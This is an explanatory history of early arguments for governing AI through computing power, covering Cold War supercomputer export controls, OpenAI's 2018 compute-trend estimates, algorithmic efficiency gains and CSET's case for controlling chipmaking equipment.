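# Early Arguments for Governing AI Through Computing Power, to 2022

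## Computing power and its regulation before 2018

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it depends on. "Compute" here covers both the computing power that trains or runs AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, argued that governments could influence AI by acting on chips and data centres. Hardware looked like a promising place to intervene because it is physical, expensive and made by few firms, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Some of the researchers hoped to deny advanced chips to a rival state. Others wanted regulators to see what AI developers were doing, or university researchers to get machines they could not afford.

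Governments had by then been restricting the sale of fast computers for decades, with nuclear weapons, codebreaking and submarine hunting in mind.

### Training, inference and chips

The AI systems in question are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network. A computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions or billions of examples. Running the trained network on new input is called inference.

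The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. To estimate the total for a training run, researchers either multiply the operations that the network needs for one example by the number of examples, or multiply the rated speed of the chips by the running time and by the share of that speed the chips actually reach. For example, 1,000 chips rated at 10^14 operations a second each and working at a third of that speed for 30 days perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Some authors prefer the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The same run comes to 1,000 petaflop/s-days. Training compute is a total number of operations, whereas the older rules on computers all concern speed, the number of operations a chip or computer can perform per second.

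Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and few of those multiplications depend on one another's results. This makes the work well suited to graphics processing units (GPUs). Hwang (2018) explains in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that engineers designed GPUs to draw images by splitting the work across many parallel cores, and researchers later found that the same layout served neural networks well. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet became the first entry in a well-known image-recognition contest with an error rate below 25 per cent, and interest in neural networks took off. An AI chip is one that does neural-network calculations much more efficiently than a general-purpose processor. Nvidia's GPUs are the main example, and Google has a more specialised kind, the Tensor Processing Unit.

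Making such a chip takes a long chain of firms, which Grunewald and Phenicie describe in *How AI Chips Are Made*. A company such as Nvidia spends a year or more designing the chip with specialised software. It fits the design to one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (smaller means newer). The design then goes to a chip factory, called a fab. Many designers own no fab and rely on a foundry, a fab that makes chips designed by other firms. Nvidia uses the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. At the fab, lithography machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other equipment etches away the exposed pattern, deposits new material, and polishes and inspects the wafer. The cycle takes hundreds of steps. Another plant usually cuts up the wafer, then tests and packages the chips. The chips are then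 installed in servers, which go into data centres. A large training run uses thousands of chips.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every few years, drove this industry's progress. A chip's cost hardly depended on what was on it, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023), so buyers got roughly twice the transistors for the same money with each doubling. But factories grew more expensive, and a new leading-edge fab, including the research behind its processes, may cost as much as $20 billion.

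### Export controls on fast computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from the Eastern Bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how these controls applied to computers. Until the mid-1980s an exporter needed official approval for nearly any computer bound for a communist country. By then manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, which nobody could track, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first models for export. Controls now concentrated on the most powerful computers, a market in which Japanese firms had begun to compete. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to regulate that market jointly, and for seven years they worked from a list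 of the ten or so fastest machines. A sale could carry conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance, or audit software that recorded what the buyer did with the machine.

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a number, 195 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). Officials calculated a machine's rating from its specifications, mainly the speed of its computing elements and the length of the numbers they handled, and to a lesser extent how quickly data moved inside the machine. Because this did not require running a program, the formula could be applied to any design, but the rating was a poor guide to how well a given machine did a given job.

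Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit of this kind makes sense only if three premises hold. There must be problems of great importance to national security that need fast computers, hostile countries must have the scientific and military skill to pursue them, and the computers must have features that allow effective control. From these premises they built a procedure for setting the limit. A limit is useless if it is below the speed of machines that a determined buyer can get anyway, which sets the floor, or above the speed a weapons designer needs, which sets the ceiling. In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and found a first group of worrying military applications at about 7,000, with another at 10,000. That left some room to set a useful limit, though they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 by the end of the decade.

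The ceiling was also falling. As algorithms and software improve, a task of fixed size needs less computing, so the computing power required for any one application falls towards the rising floor. Some applications had already fallen below it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) recounts that engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 Mtops.

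What made a machine controllable was partly a matter of judgement, and Goodman and colleagues listed six qualities that bore on it:

- **Size:** a machine that needs liquid cooling and its own room is hard to move unnoticed.
- **Age:** after two or three years a second-hand market forms and the maker loses track.
- **Scalability:** if customers can add processors themselves, a small legal machine can become a large illegal one.
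- **Units in the field:** a dozen are easy to follow and tens of thousands impossible. Companies put the breaking point anywhere from 200 to several thousand.
- **Sales channels:** with resellers in between, no single firm sees the whole route from factory to user.
- **Entry price:** below about half a million dollars, university departments and corporate divisions could buy on their own authority.

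Clusters were hard to regulate because anyone could build one from ordinary workstations and free software, and none of those parts could be controlled. In 1995 the connections between such machines were still ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so clusters did well only on problems that split into nearly independent pieces. For that reason, Goodman and colleagues largely excluded clusters from the floor. They warned, however, that the third premise would fail if the industry moved from proprietary supercomputers to uncontrollable building blocks that users could combine.

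The Clinton administration relied heavily on the study when it rewrote the rules in January 1996. The new rules divided countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies needed no licence. The second tier, which included Latin America and much of Asia, needed one above 10,000 Mtops. For the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Exports to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea, were in effect forbidden.

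*Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), faulted Goodman and colleagues for calling machines uncontrollable without empirical evidence and for not estimating the cost of control. They had also lacked the data to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers. Officials could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 Mtops when their own study called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable. After the limits were raised, the number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters also now had to decide whether a buyer was civilian, which was hard to tell in a country like China. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. Inspections after delivery were of limited use because they confirmed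 where a machine was but not how it was being used, and China had not allowed them at all. GAO also found that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from unrestricted foreign sources, which suggests that the controls still had some effect.

GAO's complaint about evidence was fair. On the direction of events, though, Goodman and colleagues were right, as the later limits for Russia, China and the rest of the third tier show:

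| Date of rule or announcement | Licence needed above (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 |
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. These figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, who write that the last increase was reportedly made because Intel had introduced its Itanium chip, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000 Mtops. The government was setting the limit according to which computers were already on sale. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically reached 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so an office machine could exceed what a civilian buyer in China had been allowed without a licence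 eight years earlier.

By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS had all called for abandoning Mtops, largely because it worked poorly for clusters. President Clinton, about to leave office, agreed that no meaningful standard existed, but a statute kept the controls in place. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, approved a new measure that counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips later gained much of their speed by calculating with shorter numbers, which this measure leaves out, and the US chip controls of October 2022 used a different measure.

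The Stanford study also found that restricting access to supercomputers had encouraged other countries to build their own. India received a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept its scientists away from it, and Indian engineers responded by building the Param 8600 from 64 commercially available foreign processors. Russian and Chinese teams were doing much the same. These machines depended on imported chips, nearly all from American companies or their licensees, because a competitive processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture. Goodman and colleagues concluded only that foreign builders would lag. In January 2003 the United States loosened its controls on chips, freeing general-purpose microprocessors for civilian buyers in most of the world, including China and Russia.

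### Proposals to slow the chips themselves

The idea of restricting chip production to hold back AI came from outside government. In an essay dated 2009 to 2012, Anthony Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster computers that would "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". Berglas reasoned that once AI was close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish developing it, and no law would stop them. Making chips, by contrast, requires large investments, many specialists and extremely precise machinery. Berglas compared chips to plutonium, arguing that anyone who has enough plutonium can make an atomic bomb relatively easily, and that the world is safer because plutonium is hard to make.

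Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, separately identified the same weak point and analyzed it at much greater length in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, with later updates). Branwen had a narrower target and distinguished two routes to human-level AI. Emulating a whole brain might need anything from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, while writing an intelligent program from scratch might need far less. Slower hardware would delay emulation more, and some people considered emulated brains the more dangerous outcome.

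Most of the essay is about feasibility. Fewer than 14 companies did the majority of the world's chip manufacturing. About 20 could produce chips at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and it used tens of megawatts of power, so nobody could hide one. All the leading fabs appeared to be in the United States or allied countries. Small accidents had large effects. In December 2010, a power interruption of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba plant cut world output of flash memory by 7.5 per cent for the quarter. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a quarter of the world's hard-drive production, and Branwen estimated that they set back the decline in price per terabyte by two years. Branwen then made four forecasts of the recovery, all of which proved too optimistic.

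The hard-drive case is weaker evidence than it seems. Branwen found that the industry had meanwhile consolidated into three manufacturers, which would have slowed price cuts even without a flood. Also, everyone involved wants to restore capacity after an accident, whereas a regulator would have to hold it down for decades against firms and governments that want it. Branwen acknowledged that a cap would raise the price of computing, hurt poor countries and slow economic growth, and that justifying it would take a very solid argument, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". The history of nuclear weapons was somewhat encouraging, since only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima. But the United States had declined to stop the Soviet programme by force while it alone had the bomb, and Branwen inferred from this that no state would ever attack a fab to delay AI. China seemed very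 unlikely to agree to a cap, and the important fabs might be Chinese by the 2040s.

Two further weaknesses are easier to see now. First, the hardware and software routes were not separate, because the neural networks that advanced AI needed both new methods and enormous computing power. Branwen acknowledged in a note that the routes shade into each other. Second, the freeze on chip speed that Berglas wanted would have left developers free to buy more chips and run them for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that better chips account for only about 27 per cent of the growth in training compute, against 40 per cent for larger numbers of chips and 33 per cent for longer training. Branwen reports that Berglas gave up the idea and no longer believed that anyone could restrict hardware effectively, but the underlying worry lasted longer. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading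 group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises Bostrom's view that advances in computer hardware are probably nothing to celebrate.

### The policy reports of 2016 and 2017

Little of this appeared in the first official reports on AI. Hwang, who reviewed them before arguing in 2018 that hardware could be a policy lever, found that they mentioned computing power mainly to explain machine learning's sudden success. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentioned more powerful computers only in passing, as one of three causes of recent progress, along with big data and better algorithms. Hwang saw the same pattern in reports from 2016 and 2017 by a House of Commons committee, the Royal Society and the World Economic Forum. The research plan that the White House published alongside its report did make better hardware a priority, but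 only because AI needed faster chips to keep advancing.

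## Two arguments of 2018: Hwang on hardware and OpenAI on training compute

Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, published his paper in March 2018. He asked how chips affect who can build AI, where it runs and which governments can interfere with it. To answer this, he studied chip design, the chip supply chain and the growing use of compute in place of data.

### Hwang's case for hardware

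A chip built for one kind of calculation is faster and uses less power than a flexible one, but it is harder to repurpose. In 2018 most neural networks ran on GPUs, which faced competition from two more specialised kinds of chip: field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which can be rewired after delivery, and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which cannot be changed after manufacture. Google reported that its ASIC, the Tensor Processing Unit, ran trained models 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of the day, though Nvidia objected that Google had left out its latest hardware. Hwang expected specialised chips to lead to training and inference happening in different places. Training would stay in a few large data centres because it needs so much computation and power, while inference would move onto phones, cameras and cars.

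Running AI on local devices instead of in the cloud would make regulation harder in some ways. A camera that recognises faces without a network connection extends surveillance to places where it used to be impractical. People who misuse AI on their own devices also avoid the cloud companies that might have noticed and stopped them. If a model is wired into a chip and turns out to be biased or easy to fool, fixing it may require a new chip. Hwang thought regulators might respond by placing more duties on whoever trains a model, before it spreads.

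A few companies dominated the supply chain. Nvidia had 72.8 per cent of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2017, and AMD had the rest. Two American companies, Xilinx and Intel's subsidiary Altera, shared 89 per cent of the FPGA market. Nvidia, AMD and Xilinx owned no fabs and relied on foundries. The foundry market was also concentrated: in 2016 TSMC held 59 per cent, followed by GlobalFoundries with 11 per cent, UMC with 9 and China's SMIC with 6. The 59 per cent covers chips of every kind, so it does not measure TSMC's share of AI chips, and it leaves out companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs. For AI, it mattered more that TSMC made many of Nvidia's high-performance GPUs.

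Hwang inferred that rival governments would compete over chips because they could control little else. Researchers publish their methods openly, anyone can download the main software tools, and more people learn to use them every year. But chips come from a few companies with large, fixed plants. This competition had already begun. A 2014 Chinese plan allocated $100 to $150 billion to the domestic chip industry, with the aim of leading the world by 2030. In 2015 the United States restricted sales of advanced processors to sites associated with the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, and over the next three years it blocked several Chinese purchases of chip companies. Hwang predicted that Taiwan's trade and investment policy would matter more as such purchases became harder.

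Hwang also saw compute beginning to replace data. A robot arm can practise on virtual objects in a simulation, and a game-playing program can generate its own examples by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi this way, without any record of human games. In meta-learning, a program searches for a good network design, which saves engineers' time but uses even more computation. These methods would favour companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had the machines, over firms whose main asset was their data. This part of the paper has held up only in part, because the next large systems were language models such as GPT-3, which needed vast amounts of human text as well as compute.

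Hwang concluded that hardware and its production are more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor and less able to evade rules. The paper named familiar policy tools:

- export controls and trade policy;
- industrial policy to secure a domestic supply, on the model of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip firms that received $870 million in public money in the 1980s and 1990s;
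- regulations and standards that favour particular ways of delivering AI products, for instance on the user's own device.

Hwang did not explain what an inspector would look for, or at what stage of a chip's life. The point about specialised chips also limits the conclusion, since nobody can easily monitor inference on millions of small devices. The case for governing AI through hardware is strongest for chip production and training.

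Hwang warned that even there, this leverage might not last. Researchers were working on systems that learn from very few examples or apply what they learn on one task to another, and either could reduce the need for compute. Dependence on chips, and worry about losing access to them, would attract money to this research. A government that restricts chips therefore gives the buyers it cuts off a stronger reason to find ways to use fewer.

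### How OpenAI counted

Hwang gave no measure of how much compute AI was using. In May 2018 OpenAI, a leading AI developer, published one in *AI and Compute*, a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the number of operations used to train each of 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. They thought this number was more likely to correlate with the power of the best models than the speed of a single chip or the size of the largest data centre.

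Amodei and Hernandez used both usual methods, and counted operations where a paper described the network in enough detail. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Each pair counts as two operations, and training takes three times as much work as running the network, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to adjust its weights. AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times. Multiplying 0.75 billion by 2, 3, 1.2 million and 90 gives about 4.9 × 10^17 operations. Amodei and Hernandez reported 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because they used less rounded inputs.

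The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's developers wrote that training took five to six days on two GPUs, each rated at 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the chips ran at a third of that speed. At that rate, two chips perform about 5.0 × 10^17 operations in 5.5 days, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two results differ by about 7 per cent, well within the intended accuracy of a factor of two or three.

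AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, was at the other end of the series. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts its training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, roughly 300,000 times AlexNet's. That is 18.2 doublings in the 61 months after AlexNet's release in September 2012, or one every 3.4 months. OpenAI's post originally gave 3.5 months, which Carey quoted in July 2018, and OpenAI later corrected it. At the pace of Moore's law, compute would have grown about sixfold in the same period. Faster chips explained part of the rise, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Large projects used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 in the two years after that.

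Amodei and Hernandez called compute "unusually quantifiable", unlike algorithms and data. They valued it as an indicator of progress and did not propose regulating it. They urged people to start addressing safety and malicious use before systems became much more capable. A 2019 addendum suggested that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic research, since some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive.

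The post also listed important results that needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in a 2017 paper. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used, so anyone watching only the largest training runs of 2017 would have missed it.

### How long the trend lasted

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the growth would continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction. The compute in the largest experiment was growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Spending on the largest experiment therefore had to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey inverted one of the rates. The range should be about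 1.05 to 1.3 years, which changes little.)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. From that starting point, a company that spent a $20 billion research budget on a single experiment could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could do so for five or six years if it spent 1 per cent of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project. New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend had between 3.5 and 10 years left at most.

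No training run came close to the size Brockman's forecast implied. Doubling every 3.4 months gives 17.6 doublings in five years, or growth of about 205,000-fold. Extended from AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's line reaches 3.8 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days in October 2022, which is 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP. On Carey's assumptions about prices, a run of that size would have cost between $115 billion and $790 billion. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the trend in record-setting systems at about 10^24 FLOP in early 2022, when OpenAI's line was more than six thousand times higher. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

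Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed almost as soon as Amodei and Hernandez measured it. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Carey's limits cannot explain the slowdown, because spending was far below them. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Carey had offered the limits only as upper bounds, so the slowdown does not contradict them.

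In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, projected training costs from the 3.4-month doubling time. They concluded that high costs, limited supplies of chips and engineering difficulties made such growth unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. It had, so their projections overstated how fast training costs were rising.

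The most thorough measurement of the period came from Sevilla and colleagues, who gathered 123 notable systems. For OpenAI's own period they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so Amodei and Hernandez had measured it about right. What changed the answer was adding later years and separating the very largest systems from the rest:

| Systems | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 |
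| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 |
| All | December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 |
| Large-scale only | December 2017 to February 2022 | 8.7 |
| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 |

The fitted growth rate for the whole decade is slower than the rate for either of its parts. The line for the first part ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10^19. This gap suggests that a few giant systems around 2017 strongly affected the result, including AlphaGo Zero, where OpenAI's line ended. Sevilla and colleagues prefer an explanation with two trends, in which the training compute of ordinary systems kept doubling at much the same rate while a few companies with big budgets started a separate, slower trend in late 2015. They concede that they picked out the large systems by eye before setting the numerical cut-off. With fewer than 20 such systems,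 the apparent slowdown could be noise. It could also reflect the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, budget limits, or large models that companies had not disclosed.

### Doing more with the same compute

Many people read OpenAI's figures as a sign that far more capable systems were close. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in February 2019, argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit had produced less progress than they thought. And if growth that fast could not last, as Carey had argued, progress should slow soon and leave systems less capable than people had hoped. Garfinkel noted that people in other sciences usually take fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that exponentially rising budgets yield new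 drugs at only a steady rate.

One could resist this conclusion by supposing that some threshold of compute is nearly sufficient for human-level AI, so that fast growth in compute brings such AI closer. Carey had calculated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days on a median estimate, an amount that the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a compelling case that this much would be nearly sufficient. Carey's estimates of the compute needed also ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, too wide a span to settle the matter.

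Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs did slow, as Garfinkel expected, but progress continued, partly because researchers learned to get more out of the same compute. To measure this gain, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image-recognition networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched it with 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass, or 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months over seven years, a period in which Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient.

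The estimated gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had nearly reached its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also had data on only a few tasks, though gains in machine translation were even faster, at 61-fold in three years. They thought they had probably underestimated progress, because their method cannot count advances that make something possible for the first time.

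Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply the effect of gains in compute. Hernandez and Brown combined OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute from 2012 to 2018 with a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and calculated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more "effective" compute. The Stanford study of 1995 had found that military tasks needed less computing power as software improved, and the same was now true of AI. This is a problem for regulators, because a limit set at a fixed number of operations, as in some later laws, lets through more capable systems every year.

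### Training compute and capability since 2018

Amodei and Hernandez had assumed that the compute in a single training run would correlate with what the resulting model could do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put that to the test with 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. They then related capability to F, the number of operations in training:

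C = k log F + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share methods and data. Their estimates averaged 0.168 (with natural logarithms), so ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.39. For comparison, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

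Training compute tracks capability among models trained in the same way, but less well across years, because b rises by about 0.3 a year, roughly half of the total advance. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give anything from no improvement to a 50-fold reduction a year, and Ho and colleagues distrust the highest estimates. But comparing individual models also supports a decline. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, scores 2.16 on their scale, slightly above the 2.09 of the much larger GPT-4.5 from 2025.

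o1-mini is a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps use compute at inference, which a count of training operations leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and also attributes it to reasoning models. Neither analysis measures training compute, so neither shows how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs.

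Developers have also become less willing to publish the details that Amodei and Hernandez used to calculate their totals, so compute is now harder to estimate from outside. In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. If the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, it would have passed 10^26 before the end of 2020. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capability, but still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, and a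 more efficient algorithm yields a stronger model from the same compute.

The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If frontier models need so little compute, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair caution, but if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, smaller clusters will eventually match those two models as well.

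Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. No developer would cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan pointed out that it does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. It also lacks the advantage that drew Hwang to hardware, which is that inspectors can count the chips in a data centre. To check a model's loss, they need its developer's cooperation.

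## CSET's case from chip costs and supply chains, and its test in export controls

Hwang had shown that a few companies make the chips AI depends on, but not which stage of production a government should control. CSET, at Georgetown University, took up that question. In January 2019, the US Commerce Department was reviewing its export controls on emerging technologies. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, wrote to advise it to control the equipment that makes AI chips, but not the chips themselves or general AI software (Matheny 2019). Over the next 15 months, Saif Khan, Carrick Flynn and Alexander Mann developed the argument in papers. They wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI, and China to keep buying its advanced chips from those countries.

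### Why software was a poor target

Software is easy to copy or steal and hard to define in law. Matheny expected a broad rule to make careful researchers share too little, while reckless ones exploited its vagueness. The rule might also drive away foreign researchers, whom American companies relied on.

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished general-purpose software from software built for one task. Companies give away general-purpose software, which Flynn compared to a machinist's shop where engineers make specialised tools. Flynn argued that controlling it would cut American engineers off from the worldwide community that improves it. Better targets were militarily sensitive data and software trained for a single purpose, such as surveillance, but existing rules already covered them. A month before Flynn's paper, the Trump administration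 had introduced a licence requirement for AI software. According to the economist Chad Bown (2020), it applied to software for satellite imagery, so it was about as narrow as Flynn recommended.

### The cost of using older chips

Controlling hardware is worthwhile only if the alternatives are much worse. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (Khan and Mann, 2020) compared the cost of doing the same calculations on different chips. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) summarised the result as two multipliers. Over a typical life of three years, a chip made with recent technology is at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar chip made with old technology. A chip specialised for AI is a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as a general-purpose processor. Together, these make a recent AI chip 100 to 10,000 times as cost-effective for training as an old general-purpose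 processor.

The three-year cost includes both making the chip and running it. For the first part, Khan and Mann estimated what TSMC charged for a wafer in 2020, by adding the cost of using up the factory's equipment to its other costs and profit. For a 7-nanometre (nm) wafer that was $2,330 plus $7,016. They then divided the price of the wafer by the number of chips it yields, for a large chip with a fixed number of transistors:

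| Process node | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer cost 82 per cent more than a 7 nm wafer, but it also yielded about 78 per cent more chips because smaller transistors take up less room, so the price per chip hardly changed. The newer chips were better to run, because smaller transistors are faster and need less power. A 5 nm chip uses about 30 per cent less power than a 7 nm chip at the same speed. Khan and Mann found that much older chips use so much electricity that training on them becomes unaffordable.

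The figure of 10,000 matters less than it seems, because the comparison is with a general-purpose processor made with old technology. Chinese companies can design AI chips, though in 2020 they were far behind and relied on American design software. If they lost access to foreign factories, they would have their specialised chips made in older Chinese ones and would face only the factor of 10. Even that factor applies only to quite old technology. Khan counted everything at 16 nm or below as state of the art, and in the table the price per chip falls by only 28 per cent between 16 and 5 nm. On this model, a country limited to 7 nm chips is not much worse off than one with 5 nm chips.

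Electricity has also turned out to be a small part of the cost of training on modern chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts it at 9 per cent of spending on hardware and energy, on average, against 44 per cent for the AI chips. Khan and Mann's estimate differs partly because they used the price the factory charges, a few hundred dollars, whereas Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 in 2022. If electricity is 9 per cent of the total, a chip that uses three times as much of it for the same work raises the total by only 18 per cent. Slower chips also add expense because a developer must buy and connect more of them.

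Khan and Mann concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips. That may be true for a company with competitors, but it does not follow for a state. They put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million, so a training run at ten times that cost would be $1 billion. Hwang had reported a Chinese plan to spend at least $100 billion on the chip industry. A government could afford several such training runs, though it would struggle to pay ten times the normal price to run AI throughout its economy. The cost model is therefore a reason to expect China to have less AI, and to have it later, but it does not show that China could not build a particular system its leaders badly wanted.

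Khan later co-wrote a report that took into account a state's ability to pay higher chip costs. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. A training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than one built from Nvidia's best chips, and IFP expected state subsidies to cover the difference easily.

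### Photolithography as the main chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can cut others off. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) judged that the hardest chokepoint for China to get around would be photolithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Six companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold 78 per cent of all chipmaking equipment, but lithography was even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost over $100 million each and which Khan considered necessary at 5 nm and below. For nodes between 45 and 7 nm, factories used older argon fluoride immersion machines, made only by ASML, which dominated that market, and Japan's Nikon.

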